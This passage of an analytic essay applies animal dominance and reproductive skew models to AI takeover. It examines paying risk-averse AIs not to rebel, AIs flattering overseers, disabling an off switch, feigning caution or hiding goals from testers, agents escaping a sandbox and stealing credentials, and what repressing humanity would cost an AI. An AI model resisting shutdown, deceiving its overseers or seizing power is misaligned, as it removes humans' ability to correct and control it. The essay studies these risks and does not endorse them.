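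Most people are not risk-neutral about money, since a thousand dollars means more to somebody who has nothing than to a millionaire. Suppose that the AI is similar and that its *utility*, a measure of how much it wants an outcome, is the square root of what it has. Four units then give it only twice the utility of one. Fighting has an expected utility of f√a, and a certain payment w has a utility of √w. The AI accepts the payment when

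√w ≥ f√a

and squaring both sides gives w ≥ f²a.

With an even chance of winning, the risk-neutral AI demands half of a, while the square-root AI accepts a quarter. At f = 0.1 the demands are 10% and 1%, and at f = 0.9 they are 90% and 81%. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the AI's demand by a smaller proportion as it becomes more likely to win, so they help humans least when the AI is most dangerous.

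An AI's attitude to risk can still determine whether humans gain by keeping it. In an example where humans would produce 1 unit alone, an AI that overthrew them would also have 1, and the two together produce 1.2, humans lose by keeping the AI if they have to give it more than the 0.2 it adds. They could therefore keep a risk-neutral AI without losing only if its chance of winning were 20% or less. If the AI's utility were the square root of its share, the limit would be about 45%. Both limits assume that humans could safely switch the AI off instead.

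The resources an AI receives could also affect its chances in a fight. Raising a few chicks does not make a subordinate bird much more dangerous, but money and computing power could help an AI prepare a rebellion. Suppose a risk-neutral AI starts with a 50% chance of winning and gains five percentage points for every 10% of the total resources that humans give it. Giving it half would raise its chance to 75%, so it would demand 75% of the total. That share would raise its chance to 87.5%, and its demands would keep growing until humans had given up everything.

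### Making an AI dislike gambles

MacAskill and Thornley start from the same problem. If a risk-neutral AI had an even chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe. That would be a large concession, it could put the AI in a position to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer. They therefore want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that an AI would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. The training would be a precaution in case an AI turned out *misaligned*, or pursued goals its developers did not intend.

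Square-root utility would not be enough, because the square-root AI would still demand a quarter of the universe. MacAskill and Thornley recommend a utility function that levels off:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α determines how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to the AI. Economists say that a utility function of this form has *constant absolute risk aversion*. In the paper's main example α is 0.01, so $100 gives the AI a utility of 0.63 and $500 gives it 0.993. Utility never reaches 1, so no amount of wealth beyond $500 could add more than 0.007.

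Let q be the probability, in the AI's estimate, that humans will keep their promise to pay. Rebelling for an enormous prize has an expected utility of f, and cooperating has an expected utility of q(1 − e^(−αw)). The AI prefers to cooperate if the payment is greater than

w = −ln(1 − f/q) / α

With f = 0.5 and q = 0.51, this comes to just over $393, which MacAskill and Thornley give as about $394. Spread over time, it is roughly 10 cents a day.

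The formula does not include the prize for winning. In the skew models, a subordinate who can fight must be given more to keep the peace as the prize grows, but this AI does not need more. The table compares the payments for a prize worth $1 million, assuming the AI is certain that humans will pay.

| Chance of winning | Risk-neutral AI | Square-root AI | AI with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $11 |
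| 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 | $69 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $810,000 | $230 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $980,100 | $461 |

If the prize were $1 billion, the risk-neutral and square-root AIs would demand a thousand times as much, while the payments in the last column would stay the same.

A deal depends on whether the AI trusts humans to pay. If the AI thinks that a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as humans are to pay, no payment is large enough to dissuade it. MacAskill and Thornley accept that their proposal would therefore fail with an AI that was almost certain of victory. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their own misalignment and help research ways to make later systems safe.

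The payments have been compared to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine does little to help them stage a coup, but it gives them something to lose. This is close to the original idea of a peace incentive, with humans in the despot's position.

The same preferences would make it hard for outsiders to bribe the AI. In the bidding game that Reeve and colleagues describe, competition between dominants can raise a helper's share. But an AI with α = 0.01 would take a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the whole universe from a rival. A larger offer would not be enough, so the rival would have to be more credible than the developers.

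An AI can be too risk-averse. If its risk aversion, α, were much higher, it would prefer a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting $394 for cooperating. Setting α too low leaves more room for error. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment needed for cooperation would rise to about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day. MacAskill and Thornley think a very capable AI's work would be worth much more than that.

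The models assume that the subordinate is a single animal, but an AI can have many copies. Paying one copy would be enough if the copies cared as much about one another's income as about their own, but humans would have to pay every copy if each cared only about its own income. MacAskill and Thornley recommend paying them all, which they estimate would cost about 0.1% of what AI companies charge for their best models.

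### Would the training work?

Developers can train an AI on choices between small sums, but they need it to behave the same way when the whole world is at stake. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) reports a first test. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious in low-stakes gambles, then offered it choices with astronomically high stakes. Before training, the model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2.45% of the time. After training, it did so between 46% and 67% of the time, depending on the method. Several other small models gave similar results.

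This is a large change, and it held at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude greater than those in training. But even with the best method, the model passed up the safe option about a third of the time. It was also answering questions about gambles rather than facing a real opportunity to take power. A capable AI might recognise that it was being trained and pretend to be cautious. MacAskill and Thornley reply that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn early, perhaps before it is capable of such deception. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it in a system that could attempt a takeover.

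### Can the same payment buy honest work?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, raised a problem that better training would not solve. In his example, humans ask a risk-averse AI how to build a much more powerful successor safely, but they cannot tell a good plan from a bad one that sounds good. The AI can rebel, with an even chance of success. It can tell people what they want to hear, in which case they will follow its advice and the successor will later destroy everyone. Or it can give honest advice, which people may reject.

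If humans pay only for advice they accept, the AI has a reason to flatter them. Honest advice might earn it nothing and still end in disaster. Byrnes calculated that honesty would be worse for the AI than rebellion unless the honest plan had more than a 50% chance of being accepted and working.

Thornley agreed that this followed from paying only for accepted plans, and proposed instead that humans pay the AI $500 for doing as they asked without being caught in anything suspicious, whether or not they liked its plan. If the humans survived and later judged the advice to be good, they would add a bonus. Flattery and honesty would then both earn the $500, but only honesty would have a chance of earning the bonus.

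The AI would also have to gain something from the $500 that a later catastrophe could not undo. Thornley calls this "banking" the payment. An AI that wanted to make paperclips could bank its pay by making some, and one that wanted paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could try launching them into space. In his example, honest advice has only a 1% chance of preventing disaster, but the AI would still prefer honesty to an even chance of a successful rebellion if it had at least a 49.5% chance of banking its pay. Thornley thinks most goals would allow this, though an AI that mainly wanted to survive would find it difficult.

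Banking might prevent a rebellion without producing careful work. Thornley concedes that once the AI has $500, it is 99.3% of the way to its maximum utility, so even an unlimited bonus can add only 0.7%. The AI would not recommend a good plan if doing so carried more than a 0.7% risk of losing its basic payment. He suggests assuring the AI that almost any plan will earn the basic payment, or reducing that payment to make the bonus more valuable. If the basic payment were $100, the bonus could add as much as 37%, but the AI would rebel if it thought its chance of success was above 63%.

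Thornley's replies make honest advice possible, but they do not remove this trade-off. Because of diminishing returns, a small payment is enough to keep the peace, since the AI would gain little from having more. For the same reason, the AI has little to gain by finding a plan that works.

Another critic argued that the AI might eventually prefer to escape because the developers could cut off its income through error, a change of policy or the decline of the company. That risk would accumulate for as long as the AI depended on them, whereas it would face the risk of an escape attempt only once. Thornley answers that an AI with α = 0.01 would care mostly about its next $400. At $10 a day it would earn that in 40 days, and it would probably not expect the developers to cut off its income that soon. His answer depends on the AI continuing to value small, frequent payments from the developers.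 An AI that had found other ways to earn money would have much less to lose by defying them.

### Would legal rights make the promise credible?

If q has to exceed f, humans need to convince an AI that they will pay. MacAskill and Thornley list several ways to do this, from personal promises and company honesty policies to a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. The most demanding is to give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, for which they cite *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein.

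In skew-model terms, these rights would make the peace incentive more secure. An AI with a bank account and an enforceable contract would not have to rely on a developer's goodwill, and it would lose property it already had if it rebelled and failed. The rights could benefit humans even if AIs had no welfare of their own, because their purpose would be to give AIs a reason to keep the peace.

Rights would also improve the AI's outside option. An AI that could rent its own computers and sell its services could leave a developer who treated it badly. The developer would then have to pay it enough to keep it from leaving as well as from fighting. A risk-neutral AI could save its earnings to improve its chances in a later conflict. A risk-averse AI would be less likely to do so, which is an argument for combining the rights with MacAskill and Thornley's training.

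A contract is only as reliable as its enforcement. While humans run the courts and the police, they can protect an AI's property and punish the AI for taking human property. If the AI became dominant, human property would be in greater danger, and the courts might no longer be able to protect it. The courts might survive if many AIs relied on them to settle disputes with one another. But a single AI that did all its work through copies of itself would have fewer disputes to settle and less use for a legal system that restrained it.

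### Despots with few children

All of these proposals assume that an agent could want power or wealth without using either to produce offspring. Human history offers a partial test, because for a long time the most powerful men had the most children.

Summers draws on the anthropologist Laura Betzig, who compared traditional societies in 1986. She found that elites in societies with more levels of hierarchy were more able to kill commoners with impunity and to impose taxes and fines. Rulers typically used their power to have more children and to help their relatives have more. In a 1993 study of ancient civilisations, Betzig found that emperors had access to thousands of women, while noblemen, who were often the emperor's relatives, had access to hundreds. Many poor men had no place in society. In many of these states, powerful men confined women to keep rivals away from them.

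The findings fit a theory in which despots seek reproductive success, but they do not prove that the rulers wanted to reproduce. A ruler who sought wealth, safety or obedience for its own sake could also have ended up with a harem. When power and offspring go together, a comparison of societies cannot easily separate these motives.

Domination and reproductive success are no longer closely linked. Stalin had as much control over his subjects as almost any ancient emperor, but acknowledged only three children. Hitler had no known children. A modern billionaire commands more resources than most ancient kings did, but usually has a family of ordinary size. These examples are not a systematic survey, but they show that extreme domination does not require correspondingly many offspring.

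Summers notes that despotism appears to have declined in recent history. This would support a link between despotism and reproduction if the decline happened because power no longer brought more children. But elections, independent courts and mass education also spread over the same period, and any of them could have restrained rulers whose motives had not changed.

The desire for power could outlast its reproductive benefits. Summers argues that the despotism of the past 10,000 years did not need new genes, because people's existing tendencies produced different behaviour in new conditions. A modern dictator still has a brain that evolved when status and reproduction were connected, even if he has no interest in having children. His behaviour is therefore evidence that domination can continue after its reproductive benefit has gone, but not that it would arise in a mind natural selection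 never shaped.

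## Does an AI need an evolved drive in order to dominate?

Evolution gave dictators their taste for power, but an AI did not evolve that way. Whether this is reassuring depends on what dominance means, because the word can refer to a payoff, a drive or a rank order. The *payoff* is what the dominant individual gains by taking a larger share. The *drive* is the feeling that moves an animal to take it, such as anger at a rival or pleasure in being obeyed. The *rank order* is the pattern of who gives way to whom.

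Skew models are based only on payoffs, and the formula for the staying incentive has no term for what the dominant wants or feels. A bird that attacked her nestmate in a hormonal rage and a bird that calculated the division could both leave the subordinate 20% of the reproduction. Biologists can ignore the difference because they assume natural selection favors behavior that matches the model's prediction. Over many generations, birds whose tempers produce bad divisions have fewer young.

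Reproductive skew models can apply to an AI without an evolved drive only if something else links its behaviour to a payoff. A goal and an ability to plan could provide that link, because a planner compares what it would achieve by sharing with what it would achieve by taking everything. Training could also do so, if developers rewarded a system for the resources it gained. The models do not apply to a program that answers a question and stops, because it has no such link.

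### Rank without ambition

Agents can form a steep rank order without wanting rank. The biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk demonstrated this with a computer simulation in *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies* (1999). Eight simple agents wander around a virtual world and tend to stay together. Each has a dominance value, D, which represents its capacity to win fights. When an agent comes very close to another, it rehearses the fight internally and attacks only if it wins the rehearsal. If agent i attacks agent j, its chance of winning is

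Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)

The program then adds the following amount to i's value and subtracts it from j's:

s × [w − Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)]

Here w is 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses, and s is the intensity of aggression. An upset changes the values much more than an expected result does.

Female agents start with a value of 8. In the fierce version of the simulation, s is 0.8 for females, so after one fight between equals the winner has 8.4 and the loser 7.6. The winner then has a 52.5% chance of winning a rematch. In the mild version, s is 0.1 and the chance is only 50.3%. On average, a fight leaves the stronger agent's value unchanged, because it wins more often but loses more in a defeat than it gains in a win. The values spread apart through luck in fights, and they spread further when s is larger.

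Hemelrijk ran each version of the simulation ten times. Dominance values were more unequal in every fierce run than in any mild one. Habitual losers kept fleeing, so high-ranking agents ended up in the middle of the group, although no agent preferred the middle. Changing the intensity of aggression produced 13 differences in behaviour. Where data on macaques existed, these differences mostly matched those between despotic and egalitarian species.

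The simulation shows that a hierarchy can form without anyone aiming for one, although the dominance still depends on a built-in rule that makes the agents attack. The agents also have no food or young to divide. Hemelrijk calls a society despotic when its hierarchy is steep, which doesn't necessarily mean that one member takes nearly everything.

An AI system could also come to dominate through the decisions of the people who use it. If a company gave more data, money and authority to whichever system did best on the last task, a small early lead, perhaps a lucky one, would help that system do best again. It could end up making most of the company's decisions without any wish to be in charge.

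### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with dominance. The cleverest humans are not usually the ones who rule or want to rule. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate because they evolved in hierarchical groups. Orangutans are very intelligent but not social, and in LeCun's account they lack this drive. He expected engineers to build AIs that resemble a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than the politician but mostly do not want his or her job.

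This is persuasive as an argument about drives. If orangutans are as LeCun describes them, intelligence alone does not create a desire for rank. But critics replied that an AI would not need that desire, because an agent with almost any goal can come into conflict with others, and controlling them helps it achieve the goal. Like some dictators who began as trusted subordinates, it might even serve people faithfully for years, gaining authority by being useful, and take control only once its position was secure.

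This reply relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same means, such as resources, power and staying switched on, are useful for very different goals. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

The strength of the argument depends on the goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch one cup of coffee, and there is a 1% chance somebody will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch, but anyone who noticed would stop it. Disabling the switch therefore improves its chances only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. Now suppose the goal is to keep a café open for ten years, with the same 1% risk every month. The robot's chance of lasting all 120 months is about 30%, so disabling the switch improves its chances as long as the chance of discovery is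 below about 70%. The robot's character is the same in both cases, but the longer task gives it a stronger reason to resist control.

LeCun's staff may therefore be safe both because their goals are modest and because they lack a drive to dominate. Most have families, limited ambitions and a fear of prison. Designers could try to give an AI similarly modest goals, as in the proposal to make AIs risk-averse, but they would have to do so deliberately and check that it had worked.

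In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AIs have goals of the relevant kind. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and come with an impulse to survive, from the "goals" of software, which are narrow and depend on context. A language model does nothing when nobody is using it. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else has a stake in fooling predators because its genes spread if the trick works. A language model gains no descendants by misleading a user, so he considers its apparent deception only an imitation.

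Boudry is right that a system can copy the language of ambition without being ambitious. But the skew models require only behaviour that tracks a payoff, not a self or an instinct for survival. A system that reliably steers events towards some result meets that requirement while it is working, even if it sits idle afterwards. And a person who loses money to a program's false statement is harmed just as much whether or not the program had a stake in the outcome.

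A reader of Boudry's essay objected, citing a July 2026 test in which AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The reader said the agents stole credentials and kept moving their operation across public services over a weekend, without human help. The reader argued that an AI does not need malice to act against people, because great skill in pursuing a task can be enough.

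The agents took access that nobody had granted them. If they took it as a means to completing their task, they did what instrumental convergence predicts, without any evolved ambition. The case also shows how much a machine can do between receiving a task and going back to waiting. But breaking in and stealing credentials is not an attempt to rule and does not require a wish for rank. The break-in happened during a test, so it is weak evidence of what the agents would do in ordinary work. It also doesn't show whether they would have kept control of Hugging Face's systems once they no longer needed it.

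### Will competition breed selfish machines?

Even if no engineer wants a selfish AI, competition might produce one. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection needs only variation, some inheritance of traits, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build different systems, copy features of the successful ones and drop the failures.

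He imagines that some firms tell their AIs never to break the law, while less scrupulous firms tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of AI has more options and so tends to win business. Firms that check every decision lose to firms that stop checking after a year without mistakes. The most successful systems would become more deceptive and power-seeking, and developers who built a kinder AI would lose customers to their competitors. Because software can change much faster than animals breed, many generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime.

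Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, but humans decide which dogs breed. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which has made many breeds meek. Biologists usually call an animal *domesticated* when people control its reproduction. By that standard AIs are domesticated, because developers decide which systems to build, copy and release.

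AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers borrow ideas from rival products and redesign whole systems at once, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents and change in small steps. The most important difference is still foresight. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without foresight.

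The distinction is sound, but it makes the outcome depend on what the breeders want and what they can see. Boudry and Friederich concede that the breeders' aims matter. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill, so a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe.

An example with invented numbers makes the second point clearer. Suppose that developers copy rule-breaking AIs 5% more often than honest ones because they get better results. If 1% of AIs break the rules at the start and nobody detects them, they make up half of the population after about 94 generations. Now suppose that testers detect and discard a fraction d of the rule-breakers in each generation. The ratio of rule-breakers to honest AIs then changes by a factor of

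1.05 × (1 − d)

which is below 1 when d is more than about 4.8%. Modest vigilance is enough if the advantage of cheating is modest. If cheating made AIs twice as likely to be copied, testers would have to catch more than half of the cheats in every generation.

Boudry and Friederich's best historical examples are industries in which failures were hard to hide. Flying became safer even as airlines competed fiercely, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and crashes are public. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Strict regulation helped make nuclear power safer too. But when an AI lies successfully, there is no visible accident, and the company that uses it may profit from the lie.

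An AI might also work out what the testers are looking for and behave well until they have finished. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the argument is circular. This reply works against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it does not address an AI that has some other unwanted goal, perhaps from an accident of training, and hides it so that developers will not remove it. Boudry and Friederich accept that such an AI could be catastrophic but leave the case aside because natural selection would not be the cause.

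The dispute resumed in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In a later reply to Boudry, they also argued that people will increasingly have to judge AIs by outward behaviour because they cannot understand what happens inside. Boudry points out that dog breeders judged dogs this way for thousands of years. The comparison is fair for today's simpler systems, but it is weaker for an AI that could, unlike a dog, study its breeder's plans and adjust its behaviour to fit them.

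The two sides agree that AIs that copy themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that such systems would have "gone feral", like escaped livestock, and that many generations of competition could then produce the selfish machines that Hendrycks fears. Müller and his colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides still disagree about how likely an escape is, and whether commercial competition could do the same damage without one.

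### Could designers copy the drive from a human brain?

Brain-like AGI is the kind of AI that might have something close to an evolved drive to dominate without having evolved. Its designers could copy the drive from humans, deliberately or by accident. Nobody has established how the drive works in people, so it is uncertain what they would be copying.

Researchers who study human status distinguish two ways of getting it, dominance and prestige. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, uses "dominance" in a narrower sense, for status gained through aggression, threats and intimidation. Prestige comes from competence or from being able to benefit others. Steven Byrnes has proposed a separate drive behind each, a "drive to feel feared" for dominance and a "drive to feel liked / admired" for prestige.

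*Neuroscience of human social instincts* starts by dividing the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that genes specify in advance. These circuits make food pleasant to a hungry person and injury painful, much as a reward function determines which results count as good when an AI is trained.

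Anything as complicated as status is hard to encode genetically. Each brain learns its own concept of a boss or a rival, so no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent it. An innate circuit has to respond to simpler signals, such as a face turning towards you or a brief, involuntary sense of what another person seems to be feeling.

Byrnes suggests that the drive to feel feared combines two such signals. One indicates that another person seems frightened or submissive, and the other how much is at stake in the encounter. Together they make the encounter rewarding. The effect is strongest when the other person is looking at you, since the fear is then probably about you. Such a circuit could have evolved because an animal that others submit to gets food and mates without having to fight for them.

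The drive to feel liked starts from a different circuit, one that makes a friend's pleasure rewarding. You tend to notice your friends' feelings most when they are looking at you or talking to you, which is also when they are thinking about you. You therefore learn to want them to feel pleased when they think about you, not just to be happy in general. If this is right, designers who copied the circuit to make an AI compassionate might also make it want admiration, but they could leave out the drive to feel feared.

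Byrnes describes these particular circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has not located the neurons, and much of his evidence comes from everyday experience. The proposal is most useful as an example of how specifically a drive would have to be described before anyone could build it or leave it out.

*Social status part 2/2* rejects the idea of an innate drive for status itself, arguing that an "innate drive to be dominant" is "at the wrong level" to be plausible as neuroscience. It argues that people have a good reason to take the lead without such a drive, because whoever leads gets to choose the restaurant, the topic of conversation and everything else. It attributes the wish to lead to both learning and innate reactions, and compares these to two kinds of caution. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, but they avoid large harmless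 spiders because of an innate reaction.

Leaving the drive to feel feared out of an AI would remove only one of the causes of dominance. A brain-like AGI with any strong preferences would still learn that being in charge helps to satisfy them. Developers could also create a desire for others to submit without copying anything from the brain. An AI rewarded each time its opponent in a negotiation backed down might come to value the backing down for its own sake.

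### When rank is the goal

An agent that wants rank only as a means will give it up when sharing yields more, but one that wants rank for its own sake may not. Suppose an AI and humans are in the position of the two unrelated birds, so the AI keeps 1.6 units if it concedes 0.4. If it instead forced people to stay and obey, they would work badly, and the AI would have only 1.3 units left after their upkeep. An AI that cared only about resources would therefore concede the 0.4.

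Now suppose the AI also values human submission as much as m units of resources. Coercion is then worth 1.3 + m. If m is greater than 0.3, this is more than 1.6, and the AI becomes a despot even though it ends up with fewer resources. A skew model that counted only resources would wrongly predict a concession.

Human rulers have made trades of this kind. John Wentworth's essay *Three Notions of "Power"* describes how foreign envoys brought gifts to the Chinese emperor Zhu Di, who reigned from 1402 to 1424, and made a show of submission. The emperor often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought, though the ceremony may also have given him security and prestige, which are harder to value.

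Wentworth thinks that humans want dominance almost as an end in itself, because the drive evolved in animals as a simple way to avoid harmful fights. He expects more capable agents to rely on trade and practical skill instead. A commenter on the essay suggests that a government motivated only by greed would protect property, enforce contracts and collect moderate taxes, since prosperous subjects yield more revenue. In the commenter's view, real governments behave differently mainly because the people who run them crave dominance.

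Other readers disagreed. One argued that dominance is the ability to make credible threats, which supports law, defence and taxation and would remain useful however intelligent the parties became. Another doubted that a dominant AI would need a market at all, since it could do everything itself. The second objection is serious because greed leads to moderate taxes only while the subjects produce something that the ruler could not get more easily without them.

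A craving for rank would also increase the payment needed to dissuade an AI from rebelling. For a risk-neutral AI without that craving, the payment is fa, its chance of winning times the prize. If the AI also valued human submission at m, the payment would rise to f(a + m). With even odds, a prize of 1 and m = 0.3, it rises from 0.5 to 0.65. An AI that valued submission far more than anything money could buy might refuse every offer humans could afford.

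The same craving could give an AI a reason to keep humans even once it could produce as much without their help. An AI that wanted only resources would then gain nothing from keeping them, but one that wanted submission would still need somebody to submit, and might keep people as long as their upkeep took less than m.

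## What if dominating costs the AI almost nothing?

Whatever reason an AI had for dominating people, it would benefit from doing so only if it gained more than it lost. For animals, the losses can be considerable.

### What dominance costs animals

Meerkats are mongooses that live in groups in southern Africa. One dominant female does most of the breeding, and she attacks or drives out subordinate females that try to breed. In *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats*, Bell, Cant and colleagues (2014) studied what she loses by doing this. They gave subordinate females in six wild groups a contraceptive, so that the dominant female had no need to suppress their breeding, and gave those in six other groups a saline injection. A year later they swapped the treatments.

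Dominants attacked and evicted subordinates less often when the subordinates could not breed. They also caught more food per minute, gained more weight during pregnancy and had heavier pups. Subordinates brought the pups more food. Part of the benefit came from having no rival litters, so the experiment does not measure how much dominants gained from having less controlling to do. But the better foraging suggests that controlling subordinates had been taking time and energy away from feeding.

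Rivals can also wear a dominant down. *Paternity and Dominance Loss in Male Breeders* (Lardy, Cohas and colleagues, 2012) analysed 18 years of records on Alpine marmots. Each additional mature male subordinate multiplied a dominant male's risk of losing his position by 1.27, so three would roughly double it. Males weighed about 260 grams less in the year they lost their position than in earlier years, a loss of up to 10% of their body mass. These are correlations, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that controlling many rivals uses up a dominant's reserves.

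Fights can also injure or kill. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, simulated groups of eight animals in which every fight weakened the fighters and raised their risk of dying. Most fighting happened early, before the animals had settled their ranks. Low- and middle-ranking animals suffered the most harm from fighting, and this harm tended to be greater when the top ranks had a larger share of the reproduction.

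Once ranks are settled, dominating others can take much less effort. According to *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, when one male primate challenges another for the top position, both experience acute stress, but an established dominant may need little more than eye contact to intimidate the others. In some small monkeys, subordinate females stop ovulating when they smell a dominant female they know. *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* suggests that the subordinates may be suppressing their own reproduction in response to a threat. Even so, *The centennial of the pecking order* notes that the bodily changes that accompany high rank can harm dominants in the long run.

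Vehrencamp's model leaves out all these losses to the dominant. *Reproductive control in cooperatively- and polygynously-breeding Acrocephalus species*, which concerns a group of warblers, limits the use of concession models to cases without them. An AI that could dominate people at little loss to itself would therefore be more like the dominant in Vehrencamp's equations than like a meerkat. The concession model's result would also stay the same, because the subordinate is protected there by its ability to leave, not by being hard to control. How little the AI loses by dominating matters more when the parties fight.

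### A contest that stays wasteful

The tug-of-war model of Reeve and colleagues describes such a fight. Let D and S be the fractions of potential output that the dominant and the subordinate spend on fighting over the division. The rest, 1 − D − S, is left for them to share. The subordinate's fighting efficiency is b, so if b is 0.01, a unit of its effort counts for a hundredth as much as a unit of the dominant's. If the two are unrelated, the dominant receives

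(1 − D − S) × D / (D + bS)

and the subordinate receives

(1 − D − S) × bS / (D + bS)

Each chooses the effort that serves it best, given what the other is doing. Setting the derivative of each payoff to zero gives two conditions:

D(D + bS) = bS(1 − D − S)

S(D + bS) = D(1 − D − S)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower gives D/S = bS/D, so D = √b × S. The weaker party therefore spends more. Substituting this into either equation gives S(1 + √b) = ½. The left side equals S + D, so the two parties together spend half of the potential output, however unequal they are. The subordinate gets √b/(1 + √b) of the other half.

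| Subordinate's efficiency, b | Dominant's effort | Subordinate's effort | Subordinate's share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 45.5% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 49.5% | 1% |

If the dominant is an AI and the subordinate is humanity, the AI in the bottom row devotes almost nothing to staying in charge. The contest wastes as much as before, but nearly all of the waste now comes from human resistance. People would keep resisting because they lose little by it. The AI takes 99% of whatever is left, so most of the output that people destroy would have gone to the AI.

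The AI would then have a strong reason to settle. Fighting leaves it with 49.5% of potential output and humans with 0.5%. If both sides stopped fighting, both would do better under any division that gave humans between 0.5% and 50.5%. Reeve and Keller showed in 1997 that animals could gain from a similar exchange, in which each gives up some reproduction to "bribe" the other not to do damage. But the AI would need to offer humans only slightly more than 0.5%, provided that each side believed the other would keep its word.

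### Is half of the output always lost?

The figure of one half depends on fighting strength rising in direct proportion to effort, an assumption that Nonacs and Hager questioned. If strength is instead proportional to effort raised to a power m, the contest uses up m/(1 + m) of potential output. That is a third when m is 0.5 and two thirds when m is 2.

The equations also let the subordinate draw on the whole group's resources, however weak it is. Reeve and colleagues drop this assumption in another version of the model, where both parties fight equally efficiently but the subordinate controls only a fraction f of the resources. If the two are unrelated and f is below a quarter, the subordinate does best to put everything it has into the fight. The dominant then does best to bring their combined effort to √f, and the subordinate gets a fraction √f of what is left.

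If humans controlled 0.01% of all resources, the contest would destroy only 1% of potential output, and humans would end up with 1% of what was left. The AI would already have 98% of potential output, so it would have much less to gain from a settlement. The simulations that Nonacs published in 2019 use yet another form, in which inefficient effort also does less damage. In that form, if dominants concede nothing and b is below a quarter, the loss and the subordinate's share both equal √b.

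Which of these versions fits better depends on how much damage weak people can do. A few saboteurs who black out a region destroy far more than the resources they use, which is closer to the version in which half is always lost. But a strike by a million people may destroy very little if the AI does not need their labour.

A contest that wastes half of everything also requires parties that cannot easily separate. If the two birds lost one of their two broods to fighting, the dominant would get only part of the remaining brood, when she could have raised a whole one alone. Nonacs points out that in a later model, which combines concessions with fighting, the contest often wastes so much that the animals ought to leave.

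### Which costs would remain?

Monitoring people could take an AI few resources, but acting on what it found might take many. Suppose it watched 8 billion people, one in a million of whom was planning sabotage, and flagged 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. The AI would have to investigate everyone flagged, or else punish about a thousand innocent people for every plotter.

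Sabotage is hard to prevent completely because an attacker needs to reach only one of the sites the defender has to protect. If an AI depended on 1,000 sites, and each had a 0.1% chance of being successfully attacked in a given year, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Spare capacity would make a single loss tolerable, but the AI would have to build and maintain it.

People could also deter an AI without being able to defeat it. The AI that produces 100 units alone would have to concede 0.4 units to keep humans cooperating. If coercing them carried even a 1% risk that they would destroy everything it had, its expected loss would be 1 unit, which is more than it would concede. Unlike with the threat behind the peace incentive, humans would gain nothing by carrying out this one, so the AI would have to believe that they might do it anyway.

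An AI could use more resources competing with other AIs than dominating humans. Extending Reeve and colleagues' equations to two equally strong AIs and a human population with b = 0.0001 raises the total waste to two thirds of potential output. Each AI uses about 17%, compared with 0.5% when it faced humans alone. The humans' share of what is left falls from 1% to about 0.01%. They would benefit from the rivalry only if one of the AIs wanted them as allies.

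A dominant that treats subordinates harshly can lose the help that made them worth keeping. Evicted meerkats often die or start new groups, which leaves fewer helpers for the pups in the original group. An AI that relied on human engineers would risk a similar loss. But an AI that produced 100 units alone and 100.5 with human help could lose at most 0.5 units.

### What repression costs a state

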